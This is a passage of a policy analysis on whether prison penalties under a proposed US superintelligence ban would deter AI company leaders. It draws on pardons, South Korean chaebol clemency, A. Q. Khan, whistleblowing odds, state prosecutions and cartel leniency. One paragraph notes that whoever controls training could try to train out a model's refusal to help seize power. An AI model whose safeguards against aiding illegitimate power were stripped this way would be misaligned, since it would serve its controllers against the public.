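Donating can also turn the people who handle an executive's case against him. *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators* (Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura, 2026) found that Democrats outnumbered Republicans four to one among 4,500 staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). When the enforcement lawyers and the defendant had opposing politics, the SEC was less likely to drop the case and more likely to impose heavy penalties or a ban from the industry. An AI leader close to a Republican president might therefore get no sympathy from career investigators and need the president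 or his appointees to overrule them.

### What is known about the recent American pardons

No published study appears to have measured whether Trump's clemency since 2025 has changed how executives behave. Todd Haugh, who studies corporate crime at Indiana University, analysed decades of clemency decisions and found that white-collar defendants were more likely than other offenders to receive pardons, especially under Trump (reported in Bantz, 2026, *Clemency Favors White Collar Offenders, New Study Shows*). That finding makes it reasonable for a wealthy defendant to hope for a pardon, but it does not show how many people have offended because of that hope.

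If recent pardons encourage fraud, the evidence will take years to appear. In Fulmer and colleagues' sample, the average fraud lasted more than three years, and the SEC took over three more to file a case. If Changpeng Zhao's pardon encouraged an executive to start a fraud in late 2025, the public might not hear about it until 2032.

In February 2025, Trump suspended enforcement of the law against bribing foreign officials. *Making Bribery Profitable Again?* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2025) examined 261 companies that US authorities had previously investigated or penalised under that law. On the day of the order, their shares did 0.69 percentage points better than market trends predicted, a gain of about $39 billion in total. The average company gained about $160 million, slightly more than the average fine under the law.

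Investors evidently thought that weaker enforcement would make these companies more profitable. Crippa and colleagues did not measure whether any company paid more bribes, and suspending a law protects the company, while pardoning its chief executive does not. But the result is a reason to expect shareholder pressure. Investors in a listed AI company might reward its leader for approaching the limits of a ban they thought the government would not enforce.

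### South Korea's pardoned chairmen

South Korean presidents have repeatedly pardoned the heads of the family-controlled business groups that dominate the country's economy, usually citing the national interest. Three of those pardoned lead or led groups that make advanced memory chips.

| Leader | Offence and year of conviction | Sentence | Clemency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Kun-hee, Samsung | Bribery, 1996 | Two years, suspended | Pardon, 1997 |
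| Lee Kun-hee, Samsung | Tax evasion and breach of trust, 2008–09 | Three years, suspended | Pardon, 2009 |
| Chey Tae-won, SK | Accounting fraud and breach of trust, 2003 | Three years, suspended on appeal | Pardon, 2008 |
| Chey Tae-won, SK | Embezzlement, 2013 | Four years | Pardon, 2015, after about two and a half years |
| Lee Jae-yong, Samsung | Bribery, first convicted in 2017 | Two and a half years after a retrial | Parole, 2021; pardon, 2022 |

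Korean judges can suspend a prison sentence only if it is three years or less, and for a long time they gave business leaders suspended three-year sentences. In 2007 an appeal court suspended a three-year term for Hyundai's chairman, Chung Mong-koo, who had embezzled company money. The presiding judge said he was unwilling to take "a gamble that would put the nation's economy at risk". The president pardoned Chung the next year. An executive who followed such cases could expect leniency from the court and then from the president.

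The governments gave mostly economic reasons. Lee Myung-bak pardoned Lee Kun-hee in December 2009 so that he could return to the International Olympic Committee and help Pyeongchang's bid for the 2018 Winter Games, which succeeded. Park Geun-hye's government said that releasing Chey would help revive the economy, and within days his group announced a 46 trillion won investment in semiconductors. When Yoon Suk-yeol pardoned Lee Jae-yong in 2022, his government hoped that Lee would help overcome an economic crisis. The pardon removed Lee's conviction and ended a five-year restriction on his employment, so the law no longer incapacitated him.

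Both men who received two pardons offended again after the first. Chey embezzled money in late 2008, months after his first pardon. In 1999, two years after Lee Kun-hee's first pardon, a Samsung company sold securities too cheaply to his children, and a court later convicted him over it. Lee Jae-yong bribed President Park's confidante after seeing his father pardoned twice.

This is consistent with clemency encouraging offending, but the cases cannot prove that it did. Nobody knows how many of these men would have offended again if they had served their full sentences. The three also had strong family and financial reasons to break the law, because much of the misconduct helped them keep control of their companies or pass it on.

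The economic argument for clemency looks weak in at least one case. Samsung Electronics made a record profit in 2017, although Lee Jae-yong spent most of that year in jail. His managers kept the factories running, and even large investments he might have approved could be delayed. But a president who believes the country needs a business leader will free him whether or not that belief is correct, so an executive deciding whether to offend has to predict what the president will believe.

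### The pardon of A. Q. Khan

The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had a stronger claim to be indispensable. In the 1970s he took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan, where he ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for the country's nuclear weapons. He then secretly supplied the same technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. After inspectors found centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya in 2003, Pakistan's government could no longer deny what he had done.

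Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004 and said he had acted without the government's authority. The next day the president, General Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him and still called him a hero. The government confined Khan to his house in Islamabad and refused to let foreign investigators question him. A court ended the house arrest in 2009, but the authorities restricted his movements until he died in 2021.

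Pakistan probably no longer needed Khan's expertise. It had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Musharraf had removed him from the laboratory in 2001 without stopping the programme. He was hard to prosecute because millions of Pakistanis regarded him as the man who had saved the country from India, and because a trial might have revealed how much the army knew about his exports. Khan later withdrew his confession and said he had taken the blame for others.

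An AI leader could acquire the same kinds of protection. If the government had secretly encouraged his project or used its results, officials would have reasons to avoid a public trial. But Khan had very little freedom after his pardon. Pakistan spared him a conviction but kept him from resuming his exports, which suggests that a government unwilling to punish a leader can still stop his work. Comfortable house arrest might frighten a profit-motivated executive much less than prison, but it would take nearly as much from someone who cared mainly about the work.

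### Whether a country would need its AI leaders

A threat of prison is credible only if the government would still want to carry it out after the offence. By then, punishing the executive can no longer prevent that crime. Punishment upholds the law and deters others, but the country may also lose his skills, his company's technology or its lead over a foreign rival. The more the country depends on him, the more it would lose, and the more likely officials are to drop the case or pardon him. If he can foresee this, the threat will deter him much less.

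Competition between states has helped people avoid prosecution before. After the Second World War, the United States recruited Wernher von Braun because it wanted his expertise in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. Concentration-camp prisoners had built his V-2 rockets, but the United States never prosecuted him. An American government that feared China was about to build superintelligence might similarly decide that it was too risky to imprison the person most likely to build it first.

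The government might even finish the leader's system itself. In the earlier example, the mission-driven leader obeyed at a 90% detection rate, which cut his expected gain from 1,000 to 100. Now suppose he thinks there is an even chance that the government would complete the system after arresting him, and he doesn't mind who completes it. His expected gain rises to 550, while his expected loss is at most 225, so he goes ahead. To deter him, the government would have to convince him that it would destroy the project, as the Sanders and Casar bill requires, even if a rival country were close behind.

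A leader who distrusts the government would find this less attractive. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons suggests that Amodei, for one, would care a great deal about who controlled the finished system.

The comparison with Khan and the Korean chairmen is weaker in other ways. Samsung alone accounts for roughly a fifth of South Korea's exports, and Pakistan had only one enrichment programme that mattered. The United States has at least five companies near the frontier of AI. Their researchers and engineers, not their chief executives, share the knowledge needed to build the models, and the models stay on the company's servers when the chief executive leaves. OpenAI became the industry's leader after Musk left its board in 2018, and it kept releasing leading models after Sutskever, its chief scientist, left in 2024.

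Loyal employees can make a leader harder to replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Prosecutors would not have to reverse themselves so quickly, but they might worry that imprisoning a leader would lead his staff to leave, perhaps for other countries. The threat worked in 2023 because Microsoft offered the staff a place to continue their work. Under a ban that applied to every company, employees would have nowhere in the United States to do the forbidden work.

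Governments sometimes punish valuable people anyway. Stalin's police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and had him design a bomber in a prison workshop. A democracy could hardly do the same, but it could offer a convicted AI expert a shorter sentence in return for supervised work. In 2020 China halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised the country's regulators. Ma largely disappeared from public life for some time, and China continued to compete in technology without him.

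An AI leader would therefore be least likely to go to prison if he controlled the only project that could match a foreign rival and his staff would not work for anyone else. Few executives can be sure of either, and an American competitor that obeyed the law would have good reason to tell the government that he was not needed.

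## Employees, state prosecutors and leaders who have already offended

A leader who thinks the government needs him may have little fear of prison, but he cannot train a large AI model alone. OpenAI credited more than 200 people in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. A forbidden project would also need directors to approve the budget, a finance officer to account for the money, and other companies to supply chips, data centres and electricity. Even if the threat of prison does not deter the leader, it can stop him by deterring enough of these people.

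### Why staff are easier to deter

Suppose an engineer shares all the leader's beliefs and also values the outcome at 1,000. Her refusal to work on the project might lower its chance of success by only one percentage point, because the others would probably manage without her. Taking part is then worth 10 to her, the same as the profit-motivated executive's gain in the earlier example. If she dreads prison as much as the leader does, she would refuse once she saw a 17% chance that the authorities would stop the project in time, while he would continue until he saw an 80% chance.

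An employee also has less reason than the leader to hope for a pardon, since she has no lobbyist and has probably given the president no money, although a president who pardoned the leader might also pardon his staff. She would lose less by refusing to take part, because skilled AI engineers can easily find lawful jobs, while the leader would be giving up his own company. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

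The bill's prison terms may not cover an engineer, although Sanders and Casar promised in their summary to penalise "any person or entity" that tries to violate the ban. Federal law punishes accomplices as severely as the main offender, so prosecutors could still try to charge her with helping. Judges do not always allow this when Congress has limited a crime to certain kinds of people. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that prosecutors could not charge a British executive as an accomplice under an anti-bribery law that did not otherwise cover him. A legislature that wanted to deter engineers would therefore do better to name them in the law.

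The chief financial officer of a listed company must certify its accounts alongside the chief executive, and already risks the same 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate. When the requirement took effect in 2002, Weston Smith, finance chief of the American hospital company HealthSouth, balked at certifying false accounts. He gave in under pressure, but went to prosecutors some months later. All five people who had served as HealthSouth's finance chief pleaded guilty, which shows that such officers can also go along with a crime for years. A jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, of the fraud, but Smith's confession had already ended it.

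### How few people would have to report it

One engineer's work adds little to a project, but she could end it by reporting it to the authorities. If n people know what the project is, and each independently has a chance q of reporting it in time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| People who know | 0.2% chance each | 1% chance each | 3% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 10% | 26% |
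| 50 | 10% | 39% | 78% |
| 200 | 33% | 87% | Over 99% |

If each person who knew had a 1% chance of reporting the leader, 161 people would have to know before the chance of at least one report reached the 80% that deters the mission-driven leader. The formula overstates the authorities' chance of stopping him in time, because people who choose to work for the same leader tend to think alike, and officials may ignore a report or act on it too late. But a leader who believes his staff might report him expects early detection, which matters far more to him than the prison sentence.

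Employees do expose corporate crime. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In health care, where the law often gives whistleblowers part of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. The study could not count frauds that nobody exposed.

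Refusal can also spread. In one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, 26 of 40 volunteers followed instructions to give another person what they thought were the strongest electric shocks. In another version, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 volunteers obeyed to the end.

An engineer has to know that a project is illegal before she can refuse to work on it or report it. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, companies would submit plans to the new department before they developed a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Staff could compare those plans with their own work. California's SB 53 already protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that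 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would protect employees who disclose problems.

Suppliers want profits and have other customers to protect, so they should respond to the threat much as ordinary companies do. Few firms can provide tens of thousands of advanced chips, which makes each of them useful to an inspector. A recent export case shows both how suppliers respond and how they can escape attention. US officials investigated Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) recounts a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents pursued the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which it went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department said it had followed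 proper procedure. It restricted exports to Megaspeed only in November 2026, when the affair had become a scandal. Nvidia, whose chief executive was due to testify before Congress, then said it would require some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips were.

### What AI employees have said in public

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development, particularly development in which AI systems design their successors. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

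The letter is weak evidence that staff would defy their leaders, because many of the leaders agreed with it. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that the world might one day need to pace AI's progress. Axios reported that Altman said much the same on a podcast. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". But the letter does show that many people who build these systems fear losing control of them, and a leader could not assume that such people would keep a forbidden project secret.

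The employees who backed the Sanders and Casar bill went further, since their own work might become illegal. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the most likely result of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Scholz stressed that he was not speaking for his employer. Only a handful of employees are known to have endorsed the bill, but a handful might be enough if they worked on the right project. Roll Call reported that Casar acknowledged others in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

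Employees have also opposed their companies on military work. Nearly a thousand at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist the Pentagon's demands for looser limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. They broke no law and risked only their jobs. Google, which had plenty of other business, decided not to renew the contract. A founder who thought humanity's future depended on a project would be less willing to give it up.

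### Loyalty, secrecy and automation

The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023 were trying to bring Sam Altman back, and staff who admire a leader that much may be reluctant to report him. They may also own shares that a scandal would make worthless. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Kelsey Piper revealed it in *Vox*. No contract can lawfully stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities, but an employee with millions of dollars at stake may not want to rely on that protection.

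People who object strongly may also leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", Global News reported. An employee with his views could do more to stop a forbidden project by staying long enough to learn about it. If every such person resigned early, the remaining staff would be those least likely to report the leader.

During the war, very few scientists quit the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build one. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project on moral grounds. Most of the project's workers outside Los Alamos did not know what they were making. An AI leader could likewise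 divide the work so that only a few people understood its purpose. But patriotism and wartime secrecy laws, which helped to keep the bomb secret, would work against the leader.

Volkswagen did something similar in peacetime. From 2006 its engineers designed software that let diesel cars pass emissions tests while polluting far more on the road. Some objected, but a manager told them to continue and not get caught, according to the facts the company admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. Outside researchers, not employees, exposed the emissions about eight years after the engineers began. The engineers had good jobs and could expect prosecution if anyone found out, much as staff on an illegal AI project would.

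Automation could remove the need for many employees. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models already wrote most of the code the company added to its own software, Nolan reported. If each person who knew about a project had a 1% chance of reporting it, reducing their number from 200 to ten would lower the chance that somebody reported it from 87% to 10%.

Anthropic recognised this danger in its constitution for Claude. It wrote that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and asked Claude to refuse to help, as a human employee might, even if Anthropic itself made the request. But building a forbidden model is not necessarily a seizure of power, and whoever controls a model's training can try to train such refusals out of it. A project would still need staff and suppliers for its data centres, so inspectors may eventually learn more from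 its purchases of electricity and chips than from its employees.

### State charges after a federal pardon

Even if the president pardoned the leader, a state could charge him under its own laws. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a state and the federal government can each punish a person for the same conduct. Alabama had convicted Terance Gamble of possessing a gun illegally, and federal prosecutors then charged him over the same gun. The rule also allows a state to charge someone after a federal prosecution.

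In 2020, federal prosecutors charged Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, with defrauding donors to a private campaign for a wall on the Mexican border. Trump pardoned him before trial, but the pardon did not cover state crimes, and New York prosecutors charged him over the same campaign in 2022. In February 2025 he pleaded guilty to one felony and avoided prison on condition that he stay out of trouble for three years. Two of his co-defendants, whom Trump had not pardoned, had received federal prison sentences of about four years and three years, so the pardon probably spared Bannon prison.

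Some states' own laws limit such prosecutions. California bars a trial if a federal court has already convicted or acquitted the defendant for the same act. It could charge an AI leader whom the president pardoned before trial, but perhaps not one pardoned after a conviction. New York gave defendants similar protection, but in 2019 it made an exception for some people whom the president pardons, chiefly his relatives, employees and associates.

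State prosecutors would also need a crime to charge, and no state appears to threaten prison for building superintelligence. They could charge fraud or hacking under general laws, or manslaughter if the system killed someone. A company that hid an illegal project from its shareholders could face charges under New York's Martin Act, which allows up to four years in prison for securities fraud.

Whether state prosecutors would act depends partly on who they are. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won the attorney general's office in five more states in the November elections, including Texas, where Elon Musk's SpaceX is based. But local district attorneys bring most criminal cases in Texas.

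A state can also have difficulty getting custody of a defendant. The US Constitution requires governors to hand over people who have fled justice in another state, but that duty does not cover someone who was never in that state. In 2025 New York's governor refused to send a doctor to Louisiana, which had charged her with prescribing abortion pills to a patient there. If a company in one state trained a model in a data centre in another, its leader might never have entered the state that wanted to prosecute him.

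### Whether federal law would override the states

Congress can override state laws, but by the end of November 2026 it had not passed a general law overriding state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such rules from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws he considered onerous.

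An executive order can make a state law harder to defend, though it cannot repeal one. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both the Justice Department and Musk's xAI sued over it. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Polis had expressed doubts about the original law from the start, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

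The main proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would apply to companies that train the largest models. As introduced in July 2026, it would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Even the original version would leave states some room to use prison as a penalty. It would preserve laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, and a state crime of building superintelligence would not obviously count as a rule on transparency, audits or incident reporting.

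A federal ban could also obstruct state prosecutions. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for breaking federal immigration registration rules, partly because Arizona could have prosecuted people whom federal officials had decided to leave alone. The court also noted that the state's law ruled out a pardon. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), it let a state prosecute immigrants for using other people's Social Security numbers, and said that an overlap with federal crimes did not by itself create a conflict. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating in an AI ban that states may punish the same conduct.

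States may not want to. The National Governors Association agreed in November that Washington should oversee AI risks of national and international scope, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia defends the states' right to regulate AI, but he too thinks catastrophic risks that cross state lines are a federal matter.

### Pressure on Colorado to free Tina Peters

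Governors can also pardon people, and a president can press them to do it. Tina Peters, an election clerk in Colorado, helped an outsider copy her county's voting system in 2021 while trying to prove that Trump lost the 2020 election because of fraud. A jury convicted her of state crimes in 2024, and a judge sentenced her to nine years. Trump pardoned her in December 2025, but The Spokesman-Review's *Colorado governor commutes sentence of Trump-supporting former elections clerk* describes the pardon as symbolic because she was not in federal custody.

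CBS News' *Colorado governor commutes Trump ally Tina Peters' prison sentence* reports that Trump threatened Colorado with "harsh measures" if it did not free Peters. LatestLY's *Colorado Governor Commutes Sentence of Ex-elections Clerk Tine Peters* reports that his administration cut off funds, ended federal programmes and denied the state disaster aid. The administration also tried and failed to move her to a federal prison. On 15 May 2026 Governor Polis, a Democrat, commuted her sentence and ordered her release on 1 June. She would otherwise have stayed in prison until at least November 2028.

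Polis commuted Peters's sentence but left her conviction in place, and he had reasons to do so apart from Trump's pressure. An appeals court had already ordered a new sentence because the judge had punished Peters for her opinions, and two people who took part in the crime had received much lighter penalties. Nobody can tell how much the pressure influenced him, but Colorado's secretary of state, Jena Griswold, thought others would conclude that people who break the law for the president "will likely not face consequences for their actions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colorado governor commutes election denier Tina Peters’ sentence after Trump pressure* (2026).

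An AI executive could draw a similar conclusion, though Peters spent more than a year and a half in prison. A state would also have an economic reason to go easy on a large AI company that employs thousands of its taxpayers. State charges therefore reduce the clemency an executive can expect, but don't eliminate it.

### Foreign courts and closing the project

A president cannot pardon a foreign crime but can usually prevent an American's extradition. Countries normally extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both places, and in the United States the secretary of state makes the final decision. The Volkswagen case shows how much staying at home can protect an executive. American prosecutors charged the company's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018. He denies wrongdoing and has stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. Oliver Schmidt,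 a manager well below him, took a holiday in Florida in 2017, where police arrested him at the Miami airport, and he was sentenced to seven years in prison.

Foreign charges can hurt leaders who travel, as most AI leaders do to raise money and build data centres. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, presents himself as a defender of privacy and free speech. France arrested him in August 2024 and accused him of complicity in crimes committed on the service. Within a month, Telegram said it would respond to valid legal requests by giving the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules. Durov said that little had changed, because Telegram had been able to do this in many countries since 2018. If the arrest did influence him, this is a rare case of an executive with a declared mission yielding to a criminal charge.

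Powerful governments can also protect executives abroad. In 2018, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at America's request, and China detained two Canadians days later. All three went home in September 2021, after American prosecutors agreed to suspend her case. A country that arrested an American AI leader might face similar pressure from Washington.

A state or foreign government may be able to stop a project more easily than it can imprison its leader. Many American companies are chartered in Delaware, whose attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers. The president has no authority over that decision. But Delaware very rarely does this, and companies can reincorporate elsewhere, as Tesla and SpaceX did when Musk moved them to Texas in 2024. Governments in Europe and Asia could also stop a project by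 refusing to supply it, because the machines and factories that produce the most advanced chips are mainly in the Netherlands and Taiwan. That would affect a mission-driven leader even if he never left the United States.

### The incentive to finish

Once a leader has broken the law, the threat of prison can work against the law's purpose. In the earlier example, a 30% chance of being caught in time deterred the profit-motivated executive, who expected to gain 7 and lose 16.5. Suppose he started anyway because he thought inspectors would never find him, and then learns that the chance is 30%. If he finishes, he still expects to be worse off by 9.5. But he can also be punished if he stops. If the authorities are just as likely to discover the abandoned project, he expects to lose 16.5 by stopping, so he carries on.

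He would stop only if stopping cut his chance of being caught to below about 17%. A leader who believed that success would make him too useful or popular to prosecute would have even more reason to hurry, and might skip safety tests.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1970 that the most severe penalty should be kept for the worst offence, because an offender who already faces it has nothing more to lose. Sanders and Casar would apply the same 20-year maximum to anyone who attempts to violate the ban. Judges could give a shorter sentence to a leader who stopped early, but the bill's sponsors do not promise one. The ban on possession makes this problem more serious, because some companies could be in violation from the day it took effect.

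People who have already offended can take greater risks to avoid being caught. Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings Bank, hid losses in a secret account. Rather than admit to them, which would have ended his career and perhaps sent him to prison, he made larger and larger bets to recover the money. The hidden losses grew from about £2 million at the end of 1992 to more than £800 million in February 1995, when the bank collapsed.

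### Rulers who face international prosecution

Political scientists have studied the same problem among heads of government. For much of the 20th century, a ruler who had committed atrocities could give up power and retire abroad. That became riskier after October 1998, when British police arrested Chile's former dictator, Augusto Pinochet, at Spain's request. In *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), Daniel Krcmaric found that rulers responsible for atrocities were about as likely as other rulers to go into exile before 1998, but became much less likely to do so afterwards.

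Krcmaric concluded that the threat of international prosecution has two opposite effects. Rulers who have already committed atrocities fight on, which prolongs wars. Those who have not committed any have a new reason to hold back, which is to keep exile available. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003 while under indictment by an international court. Nigeria gave him up three years later, and he is now serving a 50-year sentence. Muammar Gaddafi, wanted by the International Criminal Court (ICC), stayed in Libya in 2011 and died there. He might have stayed in any case, but he had seen Nigeria give Taylor up.

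In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons compared deliberate killings of civilians in countries that had experienced civil war. They found that governments killed fewer civilians after joining the ICC, and that the court's investigations and prosecutions were also associated with fewer killings. Rebels were harder to influence, but those that sought legitimacy also showed some restraint.

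Countries that join the ICC may already be growing less violent, although Jo and Simmons tried to allow for this. Their results still matter for an AI ban because the court catches very few people and many of its targets believe in a cause. The results suggest that a small risk of prosecution can restrain leaders who want other governments and the public to accept them, as the heads of most AI companies do.

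An executive has no army, so he could not resist arrest for years as a ruler can. Where a ruler would cling to power, an executive would finish the system in secret. For both, the threat of prosecution deters best before the first offence, and afterwards the offender needs a safe way to stop.

### Leniency for people who stop and confess

Suppose the law promised immunity to anyone who stopped a forbidden project, handed over the models and confessed before investigators arrived. The profit-motivated executive who had already started would stop, because he would lose 5 from the harm to his company if he confessed and 9.5 if he carried on. The mission-driven leader would carry on, because he still expects to gain 625 by finishing. Immunity would help him only if he changed his mind about the mission, perhaps because tests of the system frightened him or his rivals had verifiably halted. Without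 immunity, he might then be afraid to stop and confess.

Cartel enforcement provides the best record of such a policy. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller analysed 20 years of American cases and estimated that the 1993 leniency programme raised the cartel detection rate by 62% and reduced the formation of new cartels by 59%. Nobody can observe undiscovered cartels, so Miller estimated both effects with a model based on the number of cartels discovered, which rose just after the reform and then fell below its earlier level.

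Since 1994 the Justice Department has also offered leniency to individuals who report a cartel without their company. An AI law could do the same for engineers, finance officers and suppliers. If leniency went only to the first person to confess, each of them would feel the same pressure as a cartel's members to confess first. That could stop even a leader who would never confess.

Immunity is harder to offer to leaders who have already offended, because those who have not yet offended would also expect clemency. Suppose the profit-motivated executive has not yet started a forbidden project, and thinks he has a two-in-three chance of learning of an investigation early enough to confess and escape prison. His expected result improves from a loss of 9.5 to a gain of 0.5, so he would now have a reason to start. Massimo Motta and Michele Polo identified this danger in *Leniency Programs and Cartel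 Prosecution* (2003), which explains that reducing the penalty for cartel members who confess can make joining a cartel more attractive.

One answer is to deny immunity to the person in charge. The 1993 programme denied automatic immunity to a company that had clearly led or started the cartel. Maria Bigoni and colleagues tested the exclusion of ringleaders in a laboratory experiment on price-fixing, *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012). It did not weaken deterrence, though the cartels that survived charged higher prices. Under an AI ban, the exclusion would prevent a chief executive from planning to rely on immunity, but would leave him with strong reasons to finish the banned work once he had begun.

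A compromise would spare a leader prison only if he confessed before any investigation began, surrendered every copy of the model and accepted a permanent ban from the industry. A profit-motivated executive would still prefer that to years in prison. A leader who cared about the mission would find it much less attractive as a fallback if he broke the law, since using it would mean giving up the work.

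Companies that already own forbidden models when a ban takes effect need different treatment, because they have not yet done anything wrong. When Australia banned many semi-automatic guns after a massacre in 1996, it gave owners about a year to hand them in and paid them compensation. They surrendered roughly 650,000. An AI law could likewise set a deadline for companies to declare and surrender their models. Before that date, a leader could give up his model without confessing to a crime or relying on a prosecutor's promise or a president's mercy.
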